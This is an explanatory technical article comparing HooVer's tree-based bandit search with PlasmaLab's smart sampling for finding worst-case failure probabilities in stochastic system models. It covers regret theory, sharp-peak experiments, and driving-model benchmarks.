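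Each of the four searches returns one starting state. HooVer then makes a new set of runs from each of these states, as plain SMC does, and reports the state with the highest proportion of hits. It cannot just pick the state with the highest B, because the four B values include different smoothness allowances and the averages behind them mix results from different points. A region may also have been chosen partly because of lucky runs. An early version of the tool always used about 26,000 runs for this stage, which is almost exactly the number Okamoto's formula gives for a single starting state with an error of 0.01 and a risk of 1%.

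An engineer describes the system to HooVer in a short Python class. In the user guide's example, a particle moves at random on a plane. Its first coordinate starts between 1 and 2 and its second between 2 and 3, and it becomes unsafe when it is more than 4 units from the origin. The most dangerous starting state is the corner (2, 3), which is closest to the unsafe area. With a budget of 100,000 runs, HooVer returns (1.975, 2.994). Each coordinate is the centre of an interval 1/256 wide, so the search had reached a depth of 16. Testing the centre of every region of that size would have required 65,536 starting states.

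### From bandits to model checking

Before HooVer, Ellen, Gerwinn and Fränzle used HOO in *Statistical model checking for stochastic hybrid systems involving nondeterminism over continuous domains* (2014) to analyse stochastic systems in which a digital controller acts on a continuous physical process. Their introductory example is a cooling system that switches on and off. At some temperatures the model leaves open which of two switching rules applies, and each rule has a small chance of not working as intended. The question is how likely the system is to overheat if every open choice goes the worst way. Their earlier method combined SMC with upper confidence bounds for choices between a finite number of options, and they used HOO to extend it to choices from a continuous range.

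Their method is more general than HooVer's in that it handles a sequence of open choices mixed with chance events, whereas HooVer searches only over choices made before the first step. It also calculates a pessimistic estimate alongside the optimistic one, which gives the user a range for the worst-case probability. To do this, it works out the highest and lowest outcomes over an entire region for each random sample, instead of relying on a guess about smoothness. This requires the system's equations, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide.

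In December 2019, Musavi and colleagues described HooVer as, to their knowledge, the first work to connect statistical model checking with bandit theory. In their revised paper, they cite an earlier approach that used HOO for this purpose and say they could not obtain that tool to test it.

The two families of tools therefore overlap. Ellen and colleagues call their method statistical model checking, but its core is an optimiser. PlasmaLab's smart sampling solves a kind of bandit problem because it divides a limited number of runs among many candidates with unknown hitting probabilities.

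The December 2019 version of HooVer already made several runs from each chosen starting state, but its algorithm had no batch size to set. It used Sen, Kandasamy and Shakkottai's *multi-fidelity* HOO, which saves time by making shorter runs in large regions. Shorter runs underestimate the hitting probability because the system has less time to fail, but the error matters little there because the smoothness allowance is also large. The algorithm lengthens the runs as the regions shrink, and adds a fourth term to U to cover the error. This version of HooVer ran three such searches with different smoothness parameters, instead of the later four.

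Musavi, Sun and colleagues (2021) presented the version of HooVer with an adjustable batch size, which balances the number of runs needed against the memory used.

*HyHooVer* (2023) extends the approach to systems whose state has both continuous and discrete parts, using an algorithm called hybrid hierarchical optimistic optimisation (HyHOO) to search over their starting states. For example, a car's position is continuous but its lane is a whole number, and a car in lane 2 may not behave much like one in lane 1. The 2019 version of HooVer avoided this difficulty in its multi-lane traffic model by starting every car in the leftmost lane and searching only over the cars' positions.

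## What the mathematics predicts about sample cost

Both search methods get closer to the worst-case hitting probability as the number of runs N grows, and theorems from bandit theory bound the regret of the returned starting state by a power of N. Halving the regret takes four times as many runs if it shrinks like 1/√N, and sixteen times as many if it shrinks like 1/N^(1/4). These bounds leave out constant factors, which matter more than the powers when the peak is sharp.

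### Tree search: how many regions stay in contention

HooVer's guarantee depends on a smoothness assumption. Musavi and colleagues assume that, for some smoothness parameters ν and ρ, the hitting probability throughout the region containing the maximum is within νρ^h of that maximum at every depth h. They also assume that if the highest hitting probability in a region at depth h is within 2νρ^h of the maximum, the probability at every point in that region is within 4νρ^h of it. The assumption does not restrict the hitting probability elsewhere.

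For a tree of limited depth, some values of ν and ρ always work, because ρ can be as close to 1 as necessary. It matters how large they have to be, because large values make the search slow to rule anything out.

The *near-optimality dimension*, d, measures this slowness. A region at depth h is near-optimal if its best point is within 2νρ^h of the maximum, and d is the smallest number for which at most B × ρ^(−dh) regions are near-optimal at every depth h, where B is a constant. If d is 0, at most B regions are near-optimal at any depth. If d is positive, this limit grows by a factor of ρ^(−d) with each level.

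For the two-dimensional test function p(x) = 0.3 · exp(−r²/s), d depends on ρ. Close to the centre, p falls short of its maximum by about 0.3r²/s, so the points where p is within 2νρ^h of its maximum form a disc whose area is proportional to ρ^h. A region at depth h has an area of 1/2^h. With ρ = 0.5, the disc and the regions shrink at the same rate, so the disc covers the same number of regions at every depth and d is 0. With ρ = 0.71, the disc shrinks more slowly than the regions, so the number it covers grows by a factor of 1.41 per level and d is 1.

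Bubeck and colleagues give the general rule. If the function falls off around its maximum like the distance to the power a, and the user chose ρ for a power c no larger than a, then in D dimensions d is (1/c − 1/a) × D. This is 0 only if c = a. For a rounded peak (a = 2) and a search tuned for a straight slope (c = 1), d is D/2.

The regret bound for HOO-MB is of order

((B × log(N/b) + b) / N)^(1/(d+2)),

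where b is the batch size. With d = 0, this is roughly 1/√N, apart from the logarithm.

The proof adds up the shortfalls of all N runs, meaning how far the hitting probability at each run's starting state lies below the maximum. It fixes a depth H and bounds the total for each part of the tree:

- **Near-optimal regions at depth H or below.** Each run falls short by at most 4νρ^H, so all of them together fall short by at most N times that.
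- **Near-optimal regions above depth H.** There are at most B × ρ^(−dh) of them at depth h, and each receives one batch of its own.
- **All other regions.** The search returns to such a region only while its noise term is large enough to hide the shortfall, which takes about log(N/b) / (νρ^h)² runs. Each of these regions descends from a near-optimal one, so B limits their number too.

A deeper H lowers the first total and raises the last. Balancing them gives the exponent 1/(d+2).

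The last step is to draw a conclusion about the one starting state that the search returns from the average shortfall of the runs. This is straightforward if the search returns one of its past points at random. HOO-MB instead returns the highest-rated region at the deepest level, which need not contain the best point it sampled. Musavi and colleagues justify the step for HOO-MB by saying that it returns the best sampled point, so the step needs a better argument than the paper gives.

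The bound is also loose in how it treats batches. It only gets worse as b grows, but Musavi and colleagues observed that the actual regret first fell and then rose as they increased b from 1.

### Random drawing: how common good candidates are

Smart sampling corresponds to a different bandit problem, in which a gambler faces infinitely many slot machines and doesn't know which ones are similar. The gambler can play a known machine again or draw a new one at random. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) derives how small the regret can be after N plays.

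Their answer depends on a single number, the tail exponent β. The share of candidates within ε of the maximum is assumed to be proportional to ε^β for small ε, so a small β means that good candidates are common. The best achievable regret is of order

- 1/√N if β is below 2
- 1/N^(1/β), up to logarithmic factors, if β is 2 or more.

Carpentier and Valko prove that their algorithm achieves these rates and that no algorithm can do better on every problem with the same β. The 1/√N limit comes from noise, since N runs cannot measure even one candidate more precisely than that. Because candidates are drawn at random, the best of N would still typically fall short by about 1/N^(1/β), even if every run tried a new one.

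For a rounded peak in D dimensions, the points whose values are within ε of the maximum form a ball with radius proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(D/2), so β = D/2. The test function has two dimensions, which gives β = 1.

SiRI, the algorithm that reaches these rates, first draws a number of candidates proportional to N^(β/2) (or slightly fewer than N if β is 2 or more) and runs each once. It then keeps doubling the runs of whichever candidate has the highest upper confidence bound, and returns the one with the most runs. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam, 2018) analyses the procedure closest to PlasmaLab's smart sampling. That procedure runs every candidate once, drops the worse half, and doubles the runs per candidate in each round. Smart sampling differs mainly in giving each candidate several runs before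 the first cut.

The procedure works despite cutting after a single run because it draws enough candidates to include several good ones. A candidate at the top of the test function, with a hitting probability of 0.3, would survive all the early cuts only about 42% of the time, since it usually has no hit in the first round and then depends on a coin toss. In simulations, Aziz and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, starting with the largest possible number of candidates did as well as or better than starting with fewer.

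Their theorem needs no assumption about β. To find a candidate within ε of the maximum takes, apart from constants and logarithms, about

1/ε² + A/g

runs, where g is the share of candidates within ε of the maximum. A is the average of 1/gap² over all candidates, where gap is a candidate's distance from the maximum and those closer than ε count as zero. The second term has a simple meaning: the search has to go through about 1/g candidates, and ruling out a candidate takes about 1/gap² runs. Aziz and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, though only for strategies that never return to a candidate they have left.

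For the test function with ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 22,000 runs for the smooth peak (s = 0.1) and about 370,000 for the sharp one (s = 0.0003). Nearly all the runs on the smooth peak are used to distinguish between good candidates, while about 350,000 of those on the sharp peak are used to rule out points where the hitting probability is practically zero.

The number of candidates can be checked directly. The nearest of M random points to the centre lies at r² ≈ 1/(πM), so its hitting probability falls short by about

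0.3 / (π × s × M).

To bring this down to 0.01, M has to be about 95 on the smooth peak and about 32,000 on the sharp one. These are averages, and a search that must succeed reliably needs more. In *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018) draw (1/α) × ln(2/δ) candidates to include one from the best fraction α, which is about 115,000 for the sharp peak and δ = 5%. They also prove a lower bound on the average number of runs for any method that must work whichever candidates are the good ones, and for the sharp peak this bound is about 190,000 runs. Smart sampling treats candidates as unrelated, so it cannot beat this bound, but a tree search can if its smoothness assumption is true.

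### The rates agree in low dimensions

The table compares the rates for a rounded peak, leaving out logarithms. In the last column, the user has set ρ for a straight slope, which is more cautious than necessary.

| Dimensions | Random drawing | Tree search, ρ fits the peak | Tree search, ρ too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/N^(1/2) | 1/N^(1/2) | 1/N^(1/3) |
| 4 | 1/N^(1/2) | 1/N^(1/2) | 1/N^(1/4) |
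| 6 | 1/N^(1/3) | 1/N^(1/2) | 1/N^(1/5) |
| 8 | 1/N^(1/4) | 1/N^(1/2) | 1/N^(1/6) |

In up to four dimensions, random drawing and a well-tuned tree search have the same rate. The table omits the sharpness s because s changes how many candidates lie within ε of the maximum but not how that number shrinks with ε. In theory, a sharper peak therefore slows both methods by a constant factor.

The constant can dominate for millions of runs, though. On the sharp peak, the regret of random drawing first shrinks like 1/N, because nearly all the effort goes into finding better points. The 1/√N rate takes over only when the regret falls to about 0.0006, after roughly 12 million runs, so people would not see the exponent in the theorem at the budgets they actually use.

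The rates differ above four dimensions. In eight dimensions, the most in any of Musavi and colleagues' driving models, halving the regret takes 16 times as many runs with random drawing and 4 times as many with a well-tuned tree search. But at every dimension, an overly cautious tree search (last column) has a weaker guarantee than random drawing, which ignores distance.

The favourable column for tree search also omits a constant that grows quickly with the dimension. With ν and ρ fitted to a rounded peak, an estimate by volume gives about 16 near-optimal regions at every depth in two dimensions and about 680,000 in eight. Valko (2016), in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, calls this exponential growth unavoidable in general, since the maximum could be anywhere in the space, and concludes that such methods are practical only in low dimensions.

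A plateau has the opposite effect. In the example of one car following another, one in twelve pairs of starting positions reaches the worst-case hitting probability. By the formula for α above, 45 random candidates are enough to find one of these pairs at δ = 5%. For tree search, the number of near-optimal regions on the plateau doubles at every level of the tree, so d is large and the bound is weak. The search would still do well, because every point on the plateau is a correct answer. A large d can therefore occur in both hard and very easy problems.

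### Before the first hit

None of these rates applies until a search has a result it can learn from. Suppose the sharp peak is equally likely to be anywhere in the square. Until the first hit, every run returns the same answer, so the search's choices follow a list that could have been fixed in advance. Averaged over the possible positions of the peak, each run on that list hits with probability at most 0.3 × π × s, or about 1 in 3,500. The probability of at least one hit in n runs is therefore at most n/3,500 for any method, which is 28% for 1,000 runs.

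The limit becomes severe in higher dimensions. The table lists the average number of runs per hit when each run starts from a random point and the maximum hitting probability is 0.3.

| | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 11 | 37 | 420 |
| s = 0.01 | 110 | 3,400 | 3.4 million |
| s = 0.0003 | 3,500 | 3.8 million | 4.2 trillion |

A peak that is easy to find in two dimensions can be impractical to find in eight. If the simulator returns only hit or miss, choosing better starting points doesn't change this. A robustness score could change it, because it distinguishes one miss from another.

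Using several runs per point delays the first hit. On the sharp two-dimensional peak, the first hit takes about 3,500 runs on average with one run from each random point, 6,100 with ten and 27,000 with 100. Musavi and colleagues' batches of 100 therefore use many runs before the first hit. HooVer's four parallel searches add more. If each batch starts from the centre of its region, all four searches work through the same grid until one gets a hit.

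An evenly spaced grid is hardly better than random points. At depth 12 the regions are 1/64 wide and, wherever the peak is, at least one of their centres must lie inside the half-height disc, where the hitting probability is at least 0.15. The search has tried 8,190 points by then, whereas random drawing has a 95% chance of landing in the disc after about 4,600.

After that, the methods differ in how many samples they need. Even when random search has found a point halfway up the peak, it doesn't use that point to choose new ones, so reducing the shortfall from 0.15 to 0.01 means going from about 1,500 candidates to about 32,000. A tree search that has recognised the right region needs only four more levels, each with a handful of regions worth testing. On a sharp peak, tree search should therefore gain an advantage only once the budget covers the blind phase, and a sharper peak requires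 a larger budget. Musavi and colleagues found that the crossover point also moved to larger budgets as peaks became sharper.

### What the guarantee is worth on a sharp peak

HooVer sets ν to 1 and varies only ρ, so the smoothness assumption requires the hitting probability to drop by at most ρ^h within the region containing the peak, at every depth h. For the sharp peak, this condition is strictest at depth 11. A region touching the centre at that depth measures 1/64 by 1/32, and the hitting probability at its far corner is 0.295 below the maximum, so ρ must be at least 0.895. Even the smooth peak requires a ρ of about 0.70. HooVer's default values of ρ are 0.6 or lower, so its regret guarantee applies to neither function, although the search may still succeed.

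If the user did set ρ to 0.9, the threshold 2νρ^h at depth 18 would still be 0.30, as large as the maximum hitting probability, so all 262,144 regions at that depth would count as near-optimal. One batch of 100 runs for each would take 26 million runs. Because the tree has limited depth, one can describe this as d = 0 with B = 262,144, or as d = 5.6 with B of about 7. With either choice, or any in between, the regret bound for a million runs is at least 0.3, the largest regret possible on this function.

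Choosing ν to suit the peak doesn't make the bound useful either. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 2,500, d is 0 and B is about 16. But one term in the proof is proportional to b × ν × B, which is 4 million with batches of 100, so the bound is uninformative until the budget is well above 4 million runs. The reason is again that the allowance for unseen variation stays large, above 0.3 down to a depth of 13, and until then the search has no basis for excluding any region.

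How the tree divides the space also matters. Valko points out that any function would be trivial to optimise if the tree's first split separated the maximum from everything else. Musavi and colleagues' test function peaks at the exact centre of the square, where four regions meet at every depth. This is the least convenient position for a search that samples the centres of regions.

### The price of not knowing the smoothness

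Bubeck and colleagues left the problem of choosing ν and ρ automatically to future work. Valko, with Jean-Bastien Grill and Rémi Munos, later solved it with a method called parallel optimistic optimisation, which runs many HOO searches with different values of ρ and returns a point from the one that did best. Its regret is of order

(log²N / N)^(1/(d+2)),

compared with (log N / N)^(1/(d+2)) for a single search with the best parameters. At a million runs, the extra factor is at most about 3.7.

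HooVer takes its four values of ρ from the same scheme, but for a million runs the theory requires about 8 searches if the largest ρ is 0.6 and about 37 if it is 0.9. The constant in the theorem also depends strongly on ν. With a largest ρ of 0.9, overestimating the necessary ν by a factor of two makes the bound almost 100 times worse.

Not knowing ρ adds so few runs because only the final answer counts, so runs spent on a bad guess about ρ use up budget but do no other harm. A gambler also loses money on every bad play. In *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, Hadiji (2019) shows that for a one-dimensional function with a straight slope around its maximum, the gambler's total loss over N plays grows like N^(2/3) if the smoothness is known and like N^(3/4) if it is not, and that no strategy can avoid some such penalty. Hadiji notes that the penalty is only logarithmic when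 the goal is to find a single good point.

Hadiji observes that assuming too little smoothness weakens an algorithm's guarantee, while assuming too much may remove it. HooVer's default settings assume too much smoothness for both test peaks.

Random drawing has much less to tune, but Carpentier and Valko show that a search can estimate β from about √N of its runs and lose only very slowly growing factors. The halving procedure doesn't use β.

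The simplest form of random search also has a guarantee, but a much weaker one. Zhou and Jiang (2026), in *Blind Random Search with Noisy Loss Measurements*, study a method that keeps one current best point and compares it with a new random candidate at each step. They look for a minimum, but the argument is the same for a maximum. At step k, the candidate gets k + 1 measurements, and it replaces the current point only if it is better by more than a threshold that shrinks as k grows. The current point keeps its earlier measurements, which biases its average because a candidate with lucky noise is more likely to be accepted. Zhou and Jiang prove that the search still converges to the best point with probability 1, but they give no rate. The proof requires a unique best point clearly separated from distant alternatives and at least a fixed chance that each draw lands close to the optimum in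 value, but it does not require smoothness.

Their experiments show how slow the method can be. On a two-dimensional problem where the starting point was 6 units worse than the optimum, it took a million comparisons and about 500 billion measurements to bring the median gap down to 0.0125. A naive version, which measured each candidate only once, stalled at 0.446 because it kept a point with a lucky measurement that later candidates rarely beat. On a five-dimensional problem, the naive version was ahead at first. After about 5,250 measurements, it had tried a new point with each one, while the careful version had tried 100 points.

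The careful version is slow because it measures unpromising candidates as many times as promising ones. After N measurements it has tried only about √(2N) points, and its acceptance threshold has shrunk only in proportion to 1/N^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. The halving procedures avoid this by dropping most candidates after a few runs.

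## A controlled test: peaks from smooth to sharp

In theory, a tree search should do worse than random sampling on a sharp peak until it gets its first hits, and better after that. Musavi and colleagues tested this in the revised HooVer paper. They replaced the simulator with the made-up function that peaks at 0.3 in the centre of a square, and narrowed the peak from s = 0.1 to s = 0.0003. They ran HooVer and PlasmaLab on each version with increasing sampling budgets.

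With a made-up function, unlike a simulated car, the researchers can change only the sharpness from one version to the next, and they know the true maximum in advance. For their driving models, Musavi and colleagues had to calculate the maximum with Prism, an exact model checker, before they could tell how far a search had fallen short of it.

### PlasmaLab leads first, HooVer later

Both tools do well on smooth peaks. On sharper peaks, PlasmaLab does better with few runs, and HooVer does much better with many. The narrower the peak, the more runs HooVer needs to overtake PlasmaLab.

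The abstract of the version that Musavi and colleagues published in 2021 mentions only the later part of this, saying that HooVer has "distinct advantages" when the objective function has sharp slopes. That is good advice for someone with a fast simulator and a large budget, but bad advice if the simulator is so slow that the budget runs out before the crossover, even if the function is just as sharp.

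PlasmaLab's early lead on a sharp peak is a lead over a search that has found nothing. Suppose the total budget is 100,000 runs and s = 0.0003. With its default settings HooVer would almost certainly not get a single hit, so the starting state it returned would be arbitrary. PlasmaLab would have about 22,000 runs per round. Its scouting round would get a hit a little less than half the time, and the search would then typically end at a point with a hitting probability of around 0.1, a third of the maximum. (These estimates, and those below, are calculated from the published algorithms and are not measurements from the experiment.)

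### Why the tree search starts slowly

According to the Reliable Autonomy Research Group, each of HooVer's four searches makes 100 runs by default from every point it tries. Since all four search the same grid until one gets a hit, HooVer uses 400 runs on every empty location. PlasmaLab's main draw uses about 20 runs per location if its first estimate of the maximum is 0.05.

The table shows how long this phase lasts when the peak is at the centre of the square. Depth is the tree level at which the grid becomes fine enough to detect the peak. Once all four searches have completed that level, the chance that at least one has had a hit is at least about 98%.

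| Width of the peak, s | Depth | Runs in each search | Runs in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.001 | 7 | 25,400 | about 102,000 |
| 0.0003 | 9 | 102,200 | about 409,000 |

The last column rises as the peak narrows, the same pattern that Musavi and colleagues observed in the crossover. For the sharpest peak, the crossover is slightly more than 400,000 runs, according to these figures. A complete smart-sampling search of about 450,000 runs typically ends at a point with a hitting probability of 0.26, and HooVer needs only a few thousand more runs per search to do better.

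Much of the delay comes from the batch size. With 10 runs per point instead of 100, each search would have a 92% chance of a hit after about 20,500 runs, a fifth of the number in the table. Each point, even one near the peak, is then more likely to produce no hits, but the grid becomes fine much sooner, which matters more. The drawback is that the tree has ten times as many regions for the same budget.

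### What changes after the first hit

After one hit in a batch of 100, the search usually finishes the current level, then begins the next one with the region that produced the hit. The hit raises the region's average by only 0.01, which is too little to redirect the search immediately because the allowance for noise at that stage is about 0.19.

From there it climbs quickly. On the sharpest peak, the centres of the regions closest to the maximum have these hitting probabilities:

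| Depth | Hitting probability |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.29 |

At each level the search has to test both halves of one region, so it needs at least 14 batches, or 1,400 runs, to get from depth 9 to depth 16. Real searches take longer because noise sends some batches to neighbouring regions, but this stage is still short compared with the 100,000 runs before it.

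PlasmaLab draws its points at random, so it cannot climb towards the peak as HooVer does. It would need about 42,000 points on average for its best one to come as close to the maximum as the region at depth 16, and the 450,000-run search draws 5,000. On the smoothest peak a few hundred random points are enough, so climbing gives HooVer little advantage there.

### Was it a fair comparison?

This test was fairer to PlasmaLab than the first comparison between the tools, in December 2019. In that comparison, Musavi and colleagues ran PlasmaLab with the same settings on every driving model, using 749,711 runs each time, while HooVer had a similar regret with about 29,000. Because they tested each tool at only one budget, we can't tell how PlasmaLab would have done with 29,000 runs, or whether the better tool depends on the budget.

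PlasmaLab's total budget is hard to vary because the user sets a budget per round, and the number of rounds depends on the function. With 100,000 runs per round, a search takes about 450,000 runs on the sharpest peak and about 1.5 million on the smoothest, where about 8,500 candidates survive the main draw, compared with 11 on the sharpest. Making both tools use the same number of runs therefore requires different settings for each function.

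Musavi and colleagues connected PlasmaLab to the test function through a plug-in and derived its precision setting from the budget. By Okamoto's formula, at a risk of 1%, a round of 10,000 runs can measure one candidate to within 0.016, and a round of 100,000 can measure it to within 0.005. Matching the error to the round is sensible because the halving then continues until one candidate is left, which avoids the early stop that Parmentier later identified as a cause of poor results. But the rule does not determine how to divide the runs between rounds. On a sharp peak, PlasmaLab would benefit from a larger main draw and HooVer from smaller batches, so an expert user of either tool could move the crossover.

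The position of the peak probably put HooVer at a disadvantage. The first split of the square passes through the peak, so the centres of the regions HooVer tests are always as far from the maximum as they can be. On the sharpest peak, a given search has a 16% chance of a hit by the end of depth 8, after 51,000 runs. If the peak were at a random place in the square, this chance would be more than 80%. Moving the peak could therefore halve the number of runs HooVer needs before it starts to climb.

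The position of the maximum, at the centre of the square, could also help HooVer. An implementation that sampled the centre first would hit the maximum exactly with its first batch. If it then returned the best point it had sampled, it would solve the problem in a few hundred runs, however sharp the peak. The pseudocode from December 2019 does not do this, because it begins with the two halves of the square and never samples the centre.

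### Harder versions of the test

The experiment used a single peak, which is its main limitation because real systems may have several unrelated ways to fail. Suppose a broad hill with s = 0.01 and a height of 0.2 stands well away from the sharp peak of 0.3. HooVer would find the hill after a few thousand runs and then spend most of its budget there. In its most cautious search (ρ = 0.6), after 250,000 runs, the upper estimate for a region measuring 1/8 by 1/4 is about 0.19 once three batches there have produced no hits. The hill's estimate is at least 0.2, so the search would not return to that region. But three batches cover only about a third of such a region closely enough to detect the sharp peak.

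PlasmaLab should do much better than HooVer on this function. Its scouting round would estimate the maximum at about 0.2, so with 100,000 runs per round it would make 5 runs from each of 20,000 points. About 13 of those points would lie inside the sharp peak's half-height disc, and the best of them would easily outscore the points on the hill in the halving rounds. The whole search would take about a million runs, the same as HooVer's default budget. Without the hill, HooVer would beat PlasmaLab at that budget, but the broad hill makes the sharp peak harder for HooVer to find because the search starts climbing the hill too early.

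Adding dimensions would test a different weakness. With the sharpest peak in four dimensions instead of two, each HooVer search would need about 100 million runs to be likely to get a hit. PlasmaLab would have little chance either at such a budget, so a useful test would combine more dimensions with wider peaks. *Optimistic Optimization in R* (2023), which describes a software package for this family of methods, warns that they are mostly effective only in few dimensions because they assume so little about the function.

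Lowering the maximum from 0.3 to 0.001 would make the search hard for both tools, even on a smooth peak. A batch of 100 runs from the exact maximum would produce a hit less than 10% of the time. HooVer's noise allowance would also be far too large, because it assumes a spread of 0.5 for each result when the true spread at that probability is about 0.03. Users can change the assumed spread, but choosing it well requires a rough idea of the maximum probability.

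### Later evidence on sharp functions

*HyHooVer*, the 2023 extension to systems with continuous and discrete parts, reports better efficiency than three rivals on models with many states and on objective functions with sharp slopes. The rivals were PlasmaLab, the original HOO and BoTorch, a software library for Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to choose the next point. The comparison with BoTorch is the most informative of the three because BoTorch also learns from earlier runs, so blind sampling can't explain an advantage over it.

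However, this is not independent confirmation, because the same line of research produced the tool, the test functions and the comparisons. The algorithm behind *HyHooVer* is also part of the doctoral work of HooVer's first author. *Learning in dynamical systems with guarantees* (Musavi, 2025) presents it as a way to verify safety in systems whose equations are unknown.

The result should be easy to check, because the Reliable Autonomy Research Group has published HooVer's code with instructions for reproducing the experiments. The code includes a model called ConceptualModel, which appears to be the test function. Command-line options set the budget, the batch size, the number of parallel searches and the random seed. Repeating the sharpest case with 10 runs per point and a single search would show how much of PlasmaLab's early lead comes from HooVer's default settings.

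## Benchmarks on simulated traffic and network protocols

Researchers can set the sharpness of a synthetic peak themselves, but this doesn't show how sharp the objective functions of realistic systems are. Models of traffic and network protocols give some idea. In most published comparisons, teams tested their own tool on the kind of problem they had built it for. HooVer's developers used driving models, in which the only nondeterministic choice is where the cars start, while PlasmaLab's developers used network protocols, in which such choices arise repeatedly during a run.

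### Two cars and 4,096 starting states

HooVer's first driving models were variants of an example in which one car follows another. Musavi and colleagues write that engineers use such models to analyse the risks of automatic emergency braking, with probabilities derived from overhead traffic cameras. In a version with three speeds, each car brakes, cruises or speeds up with probabilities that depend on whether the gap to the car ahead is small, medium or large. In a version with several lanes, a car can also move to a neighbouring lane if there is enough room.

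In December 2019 they ran HooVer and PlasmaLab on three of these models, each with two cars and 4,096 possible starting states, and repeated every search ten times. The table gives each tool's error, which is the exact worst-case hitting probability minus the tool's estimate (average ± standard deviation).

| Model | Exact worst case | PlasmaLab error | HooVer error | PlasmaLab time | HooVer time |
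|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, two speeds | 0.8800 | 0.0017 ± 0.0020 | 0.0002 ± 0.0020 | 38 s | 24 s |
| One lane, three speeds | 0.8727 | 0.0022 ± 0.0021 | 0.0010 ± 0.0018 | 23 s | 26 s |
| Two lanes | 0.5918 | 0.0032 ± 0.0026 | 0.0007 ± 0.0043 | 49 s | 76 s |

PlasmaLab used 749,711 runs, enough to simulate each of the 4,096 starting states 183 times. HooVer used about 29,000 runs, about 26,000 of them to measure its final answer. Its search therefore took about 3,000 runs, fewer than one per starting state.

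Such a small search can succeed because large blocks of starting states in these models have the same hitting probability. Speeds and distance thresholds are whole numbers, so the probability changes only when the gap between the cars crosses a whole number. In the two-car example, one in twelve pairs of starting positions reaches the highest hitting probability over 42 steps, which is 0.88, about the same as in the first row of the table. The safest pair has a hitting probability of 0.78, so a search that returned a random starting state would be off by at most 0.1.

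The remaining errors on the single-lane models are mostly measurement noise. An estimate from 26,000 runs has a standard deviation of 0.002 when the true probability is 0.88, and HooVer's ten searches showed the same spread. Both tools found starting states about as dangerous as the worst one, and their results differ by one or two thousandths.

HooVer was slower on two of the three models even though it made 26 times fewer runs. PlasmaLab simulated between 15,000 and 33,000 runs per second and HooVer between 400 and 1,200. Musavi and colleagues attribute the difference in running time to PlasmaLab being a much more mature tool. The tools also simulated different code. HooVer used a Python program with continuous positions, and PlasmaLab used a whole-number version in the modelling language of the Prism model checker. Making fewer runs saves HooVer time when each run is slow, as in a detailed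 vehicle simulator, but it helps little on models this small.

Using shorter runs in the large regions of the tree cut HooVer's running time by 31% to 60%. With full-length runs throughout, it took between 45 and 111 seconds on the same models.

Musavi and colleagues also tried Storm, which calculates worst-case probabilities exactly. It needed 69 seconds and 1 gigabyte of memory for the simplest model and 89 seconds and 2 gigabytes for the three-speed model. It ran out of memory on the two-lane model, which still had only two cars. Exact tools can handle only small traffic models, so sampling is the practical option for larger ones.

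### Larger traffic scenes

The revised HooVer paper uses harder problems. Musavi and colleagues modelled platoons of cars on one lane and on several, a car merging into traffic, and a car that has to brake for a pedestrian. The models have up to 18 state variables and up to 8 uncertain starting values. The researchers ran HooVer and PlasmaLab with a range of sampling budgets and again repeated each search ten times. They conclude that HooVer often, but not always, needs fewer runs than PlasmaLab to find an equally dangerous starting state.

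They also tested the effect of batch size. With 800,000 runs, HooVer found a starting state with a hitting probability of 0.9756 using batches of 100, but only 0.8942 using batches of 6,400. Most of the gap follows from simple arithmetic. The last two columns of the table below assume that HooVer divides the runs equally among its four searches and that the true probability is 0.97.

| Batch size | Hitting probability found | Regions in all trees together | Batches per search | Standard deviation of one batch |
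|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9756 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.017 |
| 6,400 | 0.8942 | 125 | 31 | 0.002 |

Large batches measure each point very precisely, but 31 points are too few to search with. Even a search that always chose the right half would use two batches per level and reach a depth of only about 15. With eight uncertain starting values, 15 halvings cut each range in half slightly less than twice on average, so every car's position remains uncertain by at least a quarter of its original range. The trees are 64 times smaller, but 8,000 regions already fit easily in any computer's memory. Large batches make sense only when the budget is so large that the tree would otherwise become unmanageable.

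The smoothness setting ρ_max made little difference in Musavi and colleagues' tests, probably for two reasons. The four searches use different values of ρ, so one bad value wastes only a quarter of the budget. With ρ_max = 0.9, the values would be 0.90, 0.87, 0.81 and 0.66, all above the largest default value. Also, in models where crashes are common, even a search with a badly chosen ρ gets useful averages from its early batches. The setting probably matters more for the sharpest test peak, where early batches produce no hits.

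Failure is common from a state with a hitting probability of about 0.97, so the worst case is hard to find but easy to recognise as unsafe. An engineer who only wants to know whether the hitting probability can exceed 0.1 could confirm it with Wald's sequential test in about 17 runs from either the 0.89 state or the 0.97 state. The difference matters when the engineer needs the worst-case figure itself, for example to compare two braking controllers.

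Traffic models are probably also easier to search because cars that start closer together are usually in more danger. The worst starting states should therefore lie at or near the corners of the permitted range, where every position is at one end of its interval. The worst corner isn't obvious, because starting a middle car further back makes it safer from the car ahead but puts it closer to the car behind. But eight uncertain positions have only 256 corners, so 100 runs from each would take 25,600 runs. Any search tool for this kind of problem should at least do better than testing every corner this way.

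### Lanes, controller settings and Bayesian optimisation

*HyHooVer*, the 2023 extension to states with both continuous and discrete parts, has the widest comparison in this line of research. It tests the new algorithm against PlasmaLab, the original HOO and the Bayesian optimisation library BoTorch on both verification and *parameter synthesis* problems. In parameter synthesis, the engineer searches for the system settings, such as how hard a controller brakes, that give the highest probability of a good outcome. The search is the same as in verification, but over controller settings instead of starting states.

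The abstract reports that the new algorithm has an advantage on large state spaces and sharp slopes, but gives no run counts or probabilities. The comparison with plain HOO is the best controlled, because the two algorithms share a core and differ mainly in how they handle the discrete part of the state.

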